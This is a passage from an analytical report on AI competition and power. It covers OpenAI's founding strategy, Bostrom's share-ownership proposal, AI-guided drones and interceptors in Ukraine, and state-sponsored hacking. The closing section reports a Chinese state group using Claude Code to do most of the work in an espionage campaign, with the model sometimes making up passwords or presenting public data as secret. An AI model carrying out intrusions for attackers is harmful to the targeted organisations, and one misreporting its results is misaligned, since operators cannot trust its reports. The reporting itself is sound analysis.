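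The best single piece of evidence that OpenAI accelerated Google, the company it was meant to balance, is Google's response to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Google had its own conversational models but had been slow to offer them to the public. Within weeks its managers declared a "code red", according to *The New York Times*. Google announced a rival chatbot in February 2023, and in April it merged its two main AI laboratories, one of them DeepMind, to move faster. Anthropic had trained a first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research, but released a version in March 2023, once a market existed.

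The pressure from the four newcomers varied. Safe Superintelligence planned to sell nothing until it had reached its goal, so it competed for researchers and chips but gave rivals no product to compete with. xAI said it had assembled 100,000 Nvidia chips in a single data centre in 122 days in 2024, a pace that other companies then had to consider matching.

### Is it safer to have several developers?

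The case for founding such a laboratory holds only if power is safer spread across several developers than held by one, a careful developer at the frontier can set norms for the rest, and private money can keep that developer at the frontier.

In March 2016, Brockman wrote to a *Wired* fact-checker in favour of spreading power, arguing that many agents with about the same capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check. The founders have had some success in spreading it. No single company controls the best models, and investors valued Anthropic at $800 billion in April 2026, on a par with OpenAI (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*).

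A balance of this kind protects against deliberate abuse but does nothing to prevent accidents. If each of five developers independently has a 3 per cent chance of losing control of a dangerous system, the chance that at least one will do so is 14 per cent. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, argues that the value of competition depends on which danger is greater. If AGI is much like other technologies, competition is useful. If the leader may need to stop for months to test its safeguards, competitors close behind make it harder to stop.

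The founders also faced a conflict between balance and caution. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that publishing AI research openly might increase the danger. Sutskever agreed that OpenAI should share less as it came closer to building AI, and said "open" meant that everyone would benefit from the results. Keeping a laboratory's most powerful methods secret may be prudent, but it works against Brockman's balance, which requires many parties with similar capabilities.

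OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google are all subject to the same government. Their rivalry limits what any one of them can do to its customers, but a planner in Beijing has good reason to count them together as American capability. OpenAI encouraged this view in a 2024 post about its dispute with Musk, which called it critical for the United States to remain the global leader in AI. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) credits commercial competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power, and adds that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. Competition between companies can therefore spread power within a country while making that country more powerful relative to others.

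### Can a careful developer set norms?

The leading laboratories hoped that others would copy their precautions. *Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues on a 2018 workshop, similarly advised private developers to lead by example and to signal cooperation through public statements and joint research.

There is some evidence that this works. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Governments deserve some of the credit, however. Britain had asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and the companies made further commitments at a second summit in Seoul the following May.

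A leader's example can also have the opposite effect, as ChatGPT's did. And a company can easily revise norms it writes for itself. In 2019 OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model for fear of misuse, a rare case of a laboratory declining to release its best work. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, calls that worry misplaced in retrospect, though he credits it with leading OpenAI to its present approach of releasing systems in stages. The Conversation found that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024. The company still promises safe systems elsewhere, so the deletion is weak evidence that its conduct has changed, but it does show how easily the company can change its wording.

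### Can private money keep up with a state?

In 2020, Levin and Maas asked in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* what a government might spend if it believed a large engineering effort could produce AGI within a few years. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about 0.4 per cent of American output, equivalent to about $80 billion a year in 2020. Levin and Maas judged an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to be effectively beyond private means. No AI laboratory then had even multibillion-dollar annual funding, and the computing to train GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, had cost an estimated $12 million.

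The estimate was soon out of date. SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate, completed a $41 billion investment in OpenAI in December 2025, equal to half a year's spending on the imagined national project. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The American economy has grown since 2020, so 0.4 per cent of output would now be nearer $120 billion, but the four companies' plans still come to about six times as much. Their total includes ordinary cloud computing and Amazon's warehouses, but even if only a third went to advanced AI, that would be twice the national project's annual cost.

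These figures are less encouraging for a counterweight than for private industry as a whole. Google can pay for its data centres largely from its own profits, whereas a new laboratory has to attract outside investors or sell enough to satisfy them. Such money is available, but it brings obligations that OpenAI's founders had set up a non-profit in 2015 to avoid.

A state can also spend far more than 0.4 per cent. During the Second World War the United States devoted more than a third of its output to the military. A government may not need to outspend the companies, because it can direct them. Even a privately financed effort as large as a national project can end up as part of one. Bostrom notes that the American government can already demand priority for its orders under the Defense Production Act, control exports, require security clearances and block foreign investors.

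### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The promise was aimed at close finishes, which are especially dangerous in race models. It is also the only part of OpenAI's founding strategy that would reduce the number of competitors.

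OpenAI itself would decide whether the conditions had been met, and it would have to accept that a rival was both ahead and careful enough. Companies rarely think this of a competitor, especially one founded by people who quit. If two leading laboratories both made the promise and each considered only itself careful enough, neither would stop. A rival might also conceal how close it was. By 2026, OpenAI's shareholders had invested tens of billions of dollars and stood to lose much of it if the company stopped.

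The closest thing to a test came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board, after dismissing Altman, approached Anthropic about a merger, according to press reports at the time. Anthropic declined, and Altman returned within days. The board was trying to resolve a leadership crisis, and nobody had claimed that Anthropic was about to build AGI.

Altman's principles of April 2026 do not repeat the promise. He expects that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before it goes further. This could cover more situations than the charter does, but it has no trigger and would not oblige OpenAI to give way to anyone. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June, so Desmarais goes slightly too far in concluding that OpenAI will no longer step aside. But earlier that month OpenAI (2026) named the five new principles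 as its guide. OpenAI has never formally withdrawn the promise, but no rival could safely plan on OpenAI keeping it.

### From counterweight to supplier

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "military and warfare" uses by name. The company removed the phrase in a rewrite that month, as *The Intercept* first reported, but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people. OpenAI said it wanted to allow national-security work that fitted its mission, such as the tools to secure critical software that it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

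The example was well chosen, since a blanket ban would have excluded such defensive work along with targeting. But the new wording also allowed work that is harder to classify. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with the arms company Anduril to improve defences against drones. Shooting down drones protects soldiers, including those invading another country. On 28 February 2026 OpenAI signed an agreement with the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, after Anthropic had refused to give the military unrestricted use of its models.

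The 2024 change removed the rule that had kept OpenAI separate from the contest between states, though it did not by itself give any government a new capability. The charter commits OpenAI to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Selling to the world's strongest armed forces is hard to reconcile with that commitment unless one believes that American strength keeps power from becoming concentrated elsewhere. Many supporters of deterrence believe this, but it differs from the argument Altman and Musk made about Google.

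### Owning a share of the leader

Bostrom, who also co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, proposes giving rivals a share in the leading laboratory so that they have less reason to build their own. One or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares worldwide, including to governments the United States regards as adversaries. A single country might hold up to 20 per cent. The host government would regulate the company but promise not to nationalise it, and the company would place data centres in several countries to make seizure harder. In one version, a group of countries would hold cryptographic keys, and the data centres would run only while enough of those countries kept sending signed messages.

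Bostrom argues that world share ownership would be fairer than an American state project, which would exclude 95.8 per cent of humanity from ownership. On the Gini index, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means one person owns everything, he puts the state project at 0.96 and world share ownership at about 0.90 to 0.92. These figures describe the distribution of profits better than the distribution of control. In his illustration, three classes of share carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes, and founders might hold the 1,000-vote shares. If 90 per cent of shares were in the lowest class, 9 per cent in the middle and 1 per cent in the highest, that 1 per cent would cast about 85 per cent of the votes. Bostrom says votes should ideally be spread widely too, but founders and host governments would have reasons to resist.

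Military use is the plan's weakest point, as Bostrom largely concedes. A host government that saw AGI as decisive in war might refuse to let the company sell it abroad. China would then hold a share in the profits of a system that could be used against it, and would have good reason to continue its own programme. Bostrom claims only that foreign shareholding might somewhat reduce rivals' sense of urgency, and that a purely national project would alarm them more. Both claims are plausible, but a share of the profits would do little to compensate a country for losing a war.

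Supporters of a state project would answer that a government, unlike a company, can halt its own work without losing customers and guard its models as military secrets. It may also be accountable to voters, though secrecy weakens this. Harry Truman learned of the Manhattan Project only after he became president. Levin and Maas add that states, even democracies, can cooperate comfortably while AGI seems far away, but once one of them believes that enough money would produce it within a few years, its incentive to stop cooperating rises suddenly. They also warn that governments may misjudge when AGI is within reach. DARPA spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 on an AI programme aimed at something close to AGI, long before the science was ready.

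A multinational laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics, would reassure other states more because they would not have to trust a company under American law. It would also have to protect its secrets with staff from many countries, and might be too slow to keep up with private firms. Intelsat, the satellite consortium that began under American leadership, gave member states votes in line with their investment and use, but the Soviet Union stayed out and built a competing network, Intersputnik. Any shared project would face the same kind of competition unless its members also agreed to ban rival projects on their own territory. If the United States and China agreed to that ban and could verify it, ownership of the remaining laboratory would matter much less for the race between them.

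## Privately financed drones in the war in Ukraine

Unlike OpenAI's founders, who wanted to counterbalance a company, Ukrainians and their supporters abroad are using private money against an invading army. Citizens donate drones to front-line units, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt owns a company that makes them, and venture capitalists have financed European arms start-ups that supply them. Many of these drones now rely on AI, either to reach a target after jamming has cut the pilot's radio link or to intercept the attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities.

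### Donors, Schmidt and venture capital

Ukrainian charities were equipping soldiers long before the full-scale invasion of February 2022. One of the largest, Come Back Alive, was founded in 2014, the year Russia seized Crimea. In June 2022, television presenter Serhii Prytula's foundation raised about $20 million in a few days to buy three Turkish Bayraktar attack drones. The manufacturer then donated the drones, so the foundation spent most of the money on access to a Finnish radar satellite for the Ukrainian military.

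Donors soon turned to first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. Each costs a few hundred dollars, which an office or a village can raise quickly. Charities can also supply them without holding a tender. The state later took over most of the buying. For 2025 the defence ministry planned to order about 4.5 million FPV drones, far more than charities could afford.

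The foundations still do work that ministries do slowly, such as trying out new designs and training crews. LB.ua's *Drone itself is just ammunition* (2026) describes one foundation, Dignitas, whose instructors teach soldiers and part-time volunteers to fly interceptors. Manufacturers also ask Dignitas to help test their products. Some of the interceptors it received in early 2026, when manufacturers were rushing into the market, could not fly properly.

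Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011 and later chaired two US government panels on military technology. He went to the Ukrainian front for advice on building an attack drone, but soldiers persuaded him to make an interceptor instead (Schwirtz, 2026, *To Fight Iran's Drones, U.S. Taps Ukraine's Hard-Earned Knowledge*). Forbes revealed the venture, then called White Stork, in early 2024. It later became Project Eagle, with several related firms around it, according to dev.ua's *90% of "shaheeds" in Ukraine are shot down by interceptor drones*. One of these firms, Swift Beat, belongs to an Estonian company whose sole beneficiary is Schmidt (Khomenko, *Ex-Google CEO's Covert Drone Company to Supply Ukraine With AI Weapons*). The business now trades as Perennial Autonomy. Schmidt has also funded D3, an accelerator for Ukrainian defence start-ups.

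Daniel Ek, co-founder of the music service Spotify, invested €100 million in the German company Helsing in 2021 through his investment firm, Prima Materia, and became Helsing's chairman. In June 2025 Prima Materia led a €600 million funding round that valued Helsing at about €12 billion. Private investors funded the company, but the German government has paid for Helsing drones for Ukraine.

Helsing was part of a boom in funding for defence start-ups. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026) cites an estimate that venture-backed defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion between January and October 2025, more than double the total for 2024.

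### Guidance after the radio link fails

Pilots of first-person-view (FPV) drones depend on a radio link, which both armies jam, especially around the vehicles and trenches most worth attacking. The signal also weakens as the drone descends, because hills and trees block it. Many attacks therefore fail in the last few seconds.

Terminal guidance lets a computer on the drone steer it during the last seconds of flight. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. A pilot flew a drone towards a car, selected the car on his screen and waited for a red flash showing that the software had locked on. He then let go of the controls, and the drone followed the moving car by itself.

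The software is a neural network trained on hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles and aircraft. It takes over for the last 500 metres, or about 18 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour, finding the target in each new camera image and correcting the drone's course. Jamming the radio no longer works at that point, although smoke or a good decoy still might.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At those rates, a unit would need fewer than two drones for each hit instead of five to ten. These estimates do not come from controlled trials, and the gain must vary with the weather, the target and the strength of the jamming. But even half that improvement would justify the price of a small computer and a better camera.

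A human chose the target in The Fourth Law's test, so the drone does not meet the earlier definition of an autonomous weapon. But once the link fails, the pilot can no longer call off the attack, even if soldiers surrender in the last few seconds. In December 2025, *The New York Times* described an attack in which jamming disrupted the link to a drone aimed at Russian soldiers in a building, and the drone completed the attack on its own. Calibre Defence's *Bumblebee drone to bolster US counter-UAS capabilities* identifies the drone as probably the Bumblebee, from Schmidt's company.

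The Fourth Law's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, thinks drones may one day choose their own targets. He told NPR that if Russia lets machines decide in microseconds while Ukraine waits minutes or hours for a human, Ukraine will lose, and then "there's no way for us to argue about the ethics of AI." Many people in an invaded country would find this persuasive. But this reasoning is also how an arms race removes human control, because Russian engineers can make the same argument about Ukraine just as sincerely.

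### Catching a Shahed

The Shahed is a propeller-driven attack drone of Iranian design that Russia now builds itself. It flies hundreds of kilometres at about 180 kilometres an hour and explodes on impact. At first, Ukraine shot Shaheds down with missiles, aircraft and truck-mounted machine guns. Missiles were too scarce and expensive, and each truck could cover only a small area.

An interceptor drone is fast and cheap enough to chase each Shahed individually. Radar or tracking software gives its crew of three or four a position for the target that can be wrong by a kilometre. With older interceptors, the pilot then has to spot the Shahed on the screen from about 200 metres. At 280 kilometres an hour, the interceptor closes that gap in about seven seconds, which leaves little time to correct a mistake. Merops, the interceptor made by Schmidt's company, detects the target from farther away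 and locks on by itself. A soldier who had switched to it told LB.ua that it made the job 50 per cent easier.

Merops has been in use in Ukraine since May 2025. Ukrainian firms have also built interceptors that use AI, including the P1-Sun. A press report reposted by Low (2026) describes a possible next step, in which interceptors launch automatically once radar detects an attack. The head of Dignitas's interceptor project says bad weather remains the biggest problem because no camera works properly in it. One of his instructors partly disagrees, having flown interceptors through hail, snow and fog, though under manual control and without automatic lock.

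### What the 2025 memorandum delivered

On 3 July 2025 Schmidt and Ukraine's defence minister signed a memorandum on drone production. Ukraine was to receive hundreds of thousands of drones that year and more in 2026, with priority and at cost price, according to the President of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Swift Beat Sign Memorandum to Expand Production of Unmanned Systems* (2025). The drones were to include interceptors, reconnaissance quadcopters and medium-range strike drones. Volodymyr Zelensky calls interceptors the main part of the agreement in the President of Ukraine's *Memorandum Between Ukraine and the U.S. Company Swift Beat, LLC* (2025).

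When the company sells at cost, it gives up its profit, but someone still has to pay for production. At the current Merops price of about $15,000 each, 200,000 interceptors would cost $3 billion. Either most of the promised drones would therefore have had to be cheaper models, or the promise depended on money that Ukraine still had to find.

Public figures account for far fewer. Ukraine used more than 10,000 of the company's Hornet strike drones in the three months to September 2026, according to a defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). At that rate, it would use about 40,000 a year. Robotics Press' *Perennial Autonomy* credits Merops with more than 4,000 interceptions but notes that no independent party has audited the number. That number is also hard to reconcile with *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi,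 2026), which puts the total for all Ukrainian interceptors by May 2026 at just over 3,500, unless its count covers only part of the war.

Neither count includes quadcopters or interceptors that missed, and the manufacturer strictly limits what crews may disclose. Actual deliveries must therefore be higher than these figures, which are far below hundreds of thousands.

### The 90 per cent claim

The Ukrainian news site Ekonomichna Pravda reported in the summer of 2025, citing unnamed sources, that Schmidt's systems accounted for about 90 per cent of the Shaheds that *interceptor drones* had shot down. The figure is often repeated as 90 per cent of all Russia's Shaheds. Militarnyi's *9 out of 10 Shaheds Shot Down in Ukraine Attributed to Interceptors* quotes the original sentence correctly, but its headline omits the limit to Shaheds shot down by interceptor drones, and so does dev.ua's.

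If Ukraine destroys 1,000 Shaheds and interceptor drones account for 200 of them, 90 per cent of those 200 is 180, or 18 per cent of the total. Missiles, aircraft, guns and electronic jamming account for the other 800.

Even the narrower claim was probably out of date within months. Resilience Media, citing sources outside the company, reports that Merops hit 192 Shaheds in December 2025 and came second in a privately scored ranking. A system in second place cannot have made more than half of the hits. Competition may explain the change. Atlantic Council's *What it feels like under a Russian missile attack* describes how interceptors grew from one company's invention into an industry of dozens of manufacturers in about 18 months.

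### What each side pays

Interceptors made the biggest difference to the cost of air defence. Air Force Times (2026) reports the US Army Secretary's figures for Merops and the Shahed. The Russian short-range prices are estimates from a Ukrainian drone expert and a German defence publication, cited in Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026). The Hornet's price comes from TechRadar's *Ex-Google CEO is key to Ukraine's most formidable drone weapon to date*.

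| Weapon | Used by | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|
| Molniya short-range attack drone | Russia | $1,500 |
| Hornet strike drone | Ukraine | $5,000 |
| Merops interceptor | Ukraine | $15,000 |
| Shahed | Russia | $30,000 to $50,000 |
| Lancet attack drone | Russia | up to $68,000 |
| Patriot interceptor missile | Ukraine | about $4 million |

A Patriot missile costs 80 to 130 times as much as the Shahed it destroys. Supply limits the use of Patriots even more than cost does. In Noema's *The Warfare Of The Future Is Already Here*, Schmidt contrasts Russia's goal of building 1,000 Shaheds a day with the 600 Patriot interceptors that Lockheed Martin made in a year. Russia launched fewer, 6,473 in October 2026, or about 209 a day. At that rate, a year's production of Patriots would last about three days if one were fired at each drone.

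With Merops, the defender can spend less than the attacker. If half of the interceptors hit, each Shahed destroyed costs Ukraine $30,000 in drones, the low end of a Shahed's price. Merops's best shift of 2026 destroyed 32 targets with 34 drones, or about $16,000 per target. Ordinary shifts must cost more per target, and these figures exclude radars, ground stations and wages. They also exclude the value of what the Shahed would have destroyed, which may be a power station worth far more than either drone.

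The price advantage disappears against very cheap targets. Using a $15,000 Merops against a Molniya would waste money, so crews are supposed to attack Molniyas with ordinary FPV drones. Russia exploits the same problem by sending cheap decoys along with its Shaheds.

### How Russia adapted

Russia first responded to the interceptors with Shaheds that could evade them, which appeared in July and August 2025, two to three months after Merops entered service. According to Dignitas, Merops's engineers talked constantly with the crews and found a solution in two weeks. An arms ministry with formal requirements and annual contracts would have had difficulty responding as quickly.

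Russia's second response was to fit Shaheds with jet engines, which has worked better than the first. Ukraine rapidly expanded its interceptor force in early 2026, and its interceptors flew nearly 55 per cent more sorties in March than in February. According to the Atlantic Council, massed raids by propeller-driven Shaheds stopped working. Russia had tried jet-powered Shaheds in small numbers in 2025, and in June 2026 it began launching them in the hundreds, using inexpensive Chinese turbine engines. These drones can reach about 400 kilometres an hour, so most existing interceptors cannot catch them from behind. Crews have shot some down when the drones slowed to manoeuvre.

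Harasym and colleagues give the launch figures for June and July. The October figures come from the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026), and the November figures from UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. The number of jets in October is estimated from the separate interception rates for jets and conventional Shaheds.

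| Period in 2026 | Jet Shaheds launched per day | Share shot down | Not shot down per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 12 | no figure | no figure |
| July | 48 | no figure | no figure |
| October | about 126 | 66% | about 43 |
| 22–28 November | 161 | 77% | 36 |

Ukraine's defences were recovering by late November. Russia launched more jet drones each day than in October, but fewer got through. Jet drones were still the main problem, with 255 not shot down in the November week, compared with roughly 70 drones of all other types (Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). All these figures come from the Ukrainian military, which has an interest in reporting high interception rates, and a drone that isn't shot down may still crash or miss its target.

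Interception rates look higher for single raids. On 30 September the air force announced that it had downed a record 84 per cent of jet drones (The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026)). An expert in UNN's *Ukraine intercepts up to 99% of Russian attack drones* (2026) put the rate for conventional drones at 95 to 99 per cent, while the official figure for October was 89 per cent. The same expert said that Russia planned to make 3,000 jet drones a month by the end of the year. If the official launch figures are right, Russia was already launching more than that in October.

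Russia's changes to Shahed tactics thus delayed Ukraine by weeks, and its switch to jet engines delayed it by months. A private company can rewrite its software after one phone call with a crew, but a faster interceptor needs a new airframe, a factory and a buyer for large orders. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to foresee the jets. Donors could not easily have made up for that failure.

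### Russia's volunteers and AI

Private money also helps Russia. The People's Front, a movement led by Vladimir Putin, collects donations for Russian troops, and volunteer workshops supply them with FPV drones. One group from Novgorod, Ushkuynik, developed a drone that trails a thin optical fibre many kilometres long. The pilot's signals travel through the fibre, so radio jamming cannot block them. Russian units used these drones against Ukrainian supply routes in the Kursk region from August 2024, and Ukrainian manufacturers soon made their own.

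Fibre-optic cable and AI guidance are competing solutions to jamming. A fibre gives the pilot a clear picture until impact and keeps a human in control, but it adds weight and can snag. AI guidance avoids both drawbacks but leaves the final decision to software. Russia also uses AI. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that Russia's V2U drone could search for targets by itself, using a Chinese-made computer with an American-designed Nvidia processor. Export controls had evidently failed to keep such parts out of Russian weapons.

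Schmidt has become more pessimistic as a result. *Πρώην CEO της Google* (Golovan, 2026) summarises an article Schmidt published in *The Washington Post* in September 2026 after another visit to Ukraine. He argues that small Ukrainian teams used to adapt faster than Russia's large military, but that Russia now combines adaptation with mass production. A new drone may lose much of its value within months. One Ukrainian commander told him that his unit had stopped looking for targets because it had already found more than it had drones to hit.

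Schmidt sells drones, so he benefits if governments conclude that Ukraine needs more of them. But the independent figures on jet launches support his point about speed. The commander's remark shows that better AI target recognition is of little use to a unit with nothing left to fire.

### Helsing's drones at the front

Helsing's record in Ukraine is harder to assess than its value to investors. It agreed to supply 4,000 HF-1 drones, which it developed with a Ukrainian partner, and in February 2025 it announced that it would supply 6,000 more drones of its own HX-2 model. The company says that the HX-2 can hit targets up to 100 kilometres away and that its onboard AI makes it resistant to jamming.

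In April 2025 Bloomberg reported complaints that the HF-1 was expensive and had software faults. In January 2026 it reported that, according to a German defence ministry presentation, only about a quarter of the HX-2s in a front-line trial had launched successfully. Some lacked AI functions that Helsing had advertised, and Ukraine had no plans to order more for the time being. Helsing rejected the criticism and said that the HX-2 stays on target when jamming breaks its radio link.

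In February 2026 the German parliament's budget committee still approved first orders of roughly €270 million each from Helsing and its rival Stark for Germany's own forces. Stark's investors include Peter Thiel. The *Financial Times* had reported in November 2025 that the company's attack drone missed in all four attempts during trials with British and German troops.

Failures in early trials are normal for weapons, and a launcher fault is weak evidence of a problem in the guidance software. The reports do show, however, that a high valuation is poor evidence of performance in combat. Investors value a company on the orders they expect, and European governments rearming in a hurry may buy a product before it works well. Front-line crews judge more strictly, and one of Schmidt's advantages was that he listened to them before settling on a product.

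### Investors who profit from tension

After the 2025 funding round, several bands, including Massive Attack, announced that they would remove their music from Spotify in protest at Ek's investment, because they did not want their work to finance weapons. Helsing replied that its technology served European countries and the defence of Ukraine. Ek has presented the investment as a contribution to protecting European democracies, and he may also make a great deal of money from it.

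Bego attributes the growth in investment largely to the promise of high government spending and to interest in what AI can do in battle. These investors gain when governments feel threatened, and lose if peace cuts military budgets. This gives them the same motive as other arms suppliers to lobby for orders, though it doesn't make them responsible for the war, which Russia started. Bego also warns that closer ties between technology companies and armed forces could increase distrust between states.

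Schmidt agreed to supply Ukraine at cost, but the war has also given his company a record it can use to win sales elsewhere. In May 2026 the Pentagon awarded the company a three-year contract worth up to $500 million for Merops, the Bumblebee and the Hornet (DroneXL (2026)), though it had placed no orders under the contract by July (Janes (2026)). Later in the year the Hornet's maker won the long-range strike category of a Pentagon drone contest by 9.2 points, as TechRadar's *US drone company owned by Google's former CEO* reports.

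Foreign companies also gain data. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, as saying after meeting Palantir's chief executive that partners could train AI models on real data from a modern war while Ukraine got new systems sooner. This is a sensible bargain for Ukraine, but it also gives the companies knowledge they can use in weapons for any other customer.

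### Do cheap drones favour defence?

The argument that drones favour the defender starts with the land war. Attackers have to leave cover and move, and cheap drones now watch most of the front and strike whatever moves there. According to Schmidt, about 80 per cent of Ukrainian casualties occur while soldiers are moving between positions. Troops in deep shelters are safer, which helps the side trying to hold ground. Interceptors seem to extend the advantage to the air, since a $15,000 interceptor can destroy a drone that costs at least twice as much.

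In the air, however, the advantage has changed sides repeatedly. Cheap Shaheds favoured the attacker as long as Ukraine had to answer them with missiles. Interceptors then favoured the defender, until the jets arrived. Even at the front, it is uncertain which side has the advantage. The Ukrainian General Staff claims to have shot down 7,225 (91 per cent) of the 7,947 Lancets and Molniyas that Russia used in one week in autumn 2026. Libertad Digital points out that the claim covers only seven days and gives no breakdown of the weapons or personnel involved, so it is impossible to say what the defence cost.

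The same company can also supply both defensive and offensive weapons. Merops can do little except shoot down aircraft. The Hornet can fly more than 200 kilometres, and Ukraine uses it to strike targets inside Russia. Ukrainians see these strikes as part of their defence because they destroy an invading army's fuel and ammunition, but a Russian planner will see the Hornet as an American-made attack weapon. In June 2026, the Russian foreign ministry's envoy Rodion Miroshnik named Schmidt as the owner of the Hornet's manufacturer and said that foreign suppliers shared responsibility for war crimes (TASS's *Company making Hornet drones for attacks on Russia owned by Google ex-head* (2026)). His statement is propaganda, but it shows that private ownership does not keep a programme out of the dispute between states.

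### Did private money offset Russia or prolong the war?

Private programmes reduced Russia's advantage in the air. They paid for designs before the state was ready to buy them. The interceptor is the clearest success, because it helped make massed raids by ordinary Shaheds ineffective. The offset is only partial, because jets still get through in large numbers and the Ukrainian military says it needs better defences against ballistic missiles, for which the companies offer only plans. No one can separate the contribution of private money from that of the air force, the state's own purchases and foreign aid. *Ukraine Is Not Losing. Russia Is Not Winning* notes that Europeans provided money after the Trump administration stopped military and financial aid in 2025.

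Critics of arming Ukraine say that such help only prolongs a stalemate. In a discussion published by Carnegie Endowment (2026) in August, analysts expected a more protracted war, partly because Zelensky was no longer desperate for a deal. If drones strengthened his position, they probably helped to prolong the fighting. But the critics assume that a weaker Ukraine would have led to a tolerable peace. Under the deterrence model, it would have led to a Russian victory and perhaps another invasion. The private programmes have so far been worthwhile as a way of preventing conquest, but they have done little to end the war.

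Privately financed drones have not slowed the competition. Each Ukrainian improvement gave Russia a reason to change its own drones. This does not prove that restraint would have worked, because Russia was expanding Shahed production at the start of 2026 anyway. Russia was already attacking Ukraine, so a security dilemma is hardly needed to explain why it was arming.

### From Ukraine to other wars

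The technology has spread quickly, mostly through sales. The United States now uses Merops in the Middle East against the Iranian version of the drone that Merops was built to stop. When Zelensky toured the Gulf in March 2026, the leaders of Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia wanted to buy interceptors like Ukraine's. European states need them too. After Russian drones entered NATO airspace in 2025, the alliance relied mainly on fighter jets to patrol its eastern flank, which exposed its lack of affordable interceptors (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

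Exports of interceptors are among the less dangerous results of the war, since they protect cities and threaten few people. Strike drones and terminal guidance are more dangerous because they are as useful to an aggressor or a criminal gang as to a defender. Kempkey and colleagues describe a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge. They also stress that people learn things in war zones that they cannot learn from published software, such as how to evade countermeasures. Iran supplied the Shahed to Russia, where engineers have improved it during the war, and nothing prevents those improvements from reaching Iran.

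Manufacturers can delay copying. Merops destroys itself so that Russian engineers cannot examine it, and its maker forbids close-up photographs. The head of the Dignitas project complained that the Polish armed forces had put pictures of the system online after Ukrainian crews had kept it secret since May 2025.

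## State-sponsored hacking with AI and the companies' defensive programmes

Unlike the makers of the Merops interceptor, who could hide it from Russian engineers, AI companies sell their models to the public, so a foreign intelligence service can become a customer. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude Code, its programming tool, in an espionage campaign it had detected two months earlier. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said that China does not support hacking.

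### The GTG-1002 campaign

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group tried to break into about thirty organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. People chose the targets. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, from examining the targets' systems to sorting the stolen data, and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

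If a model does 80 per cent of the work, the same staff can run five times as many campaigns, and at 90 per cent, ten times as many. The real gain was probably smaller, because the model sometimes made up passwords or presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results.

Outside researchers doubted how autonomous the attacks had been. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes Daniel Card, who called the disclosure a marketing stunt, and Dan Tentler, who did not believe that attackers could get more out of these models than everyone else does. Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the traces that let other organisations check their networks for the same intruders. The Stack reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told an American senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were playing him.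 Anthropic had to correct its account a day after publishing it, replacing the claim that the model made thousands of requests per second. At its peak, the model made thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

Without the traces, outsiders can confirm neither the attribution nor the claim that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. These critics disputed how new and how automated the campaign was, but none showed that the intrusions had not happened. Even a model that did only half the work would let an intelligence service run twice as many campaigns.

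A victim usually can't tell whether an intruder has come to copy files or to prepare for sabotage, because both require the same access. Spying with AI can therefore alarm a government as much as preparations for an attack would. Misuse of AI has also continued. A catalogue entry for Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 lists codes for 37 groups but doesn't identify which work for states. Google has confirmed that attackers used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*.

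### Defenders first

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and declined to release it to the public. The company said the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quoted a leaked draft that warned of a coming wave of models whose attacks would "far outpace the efforts of defenders".

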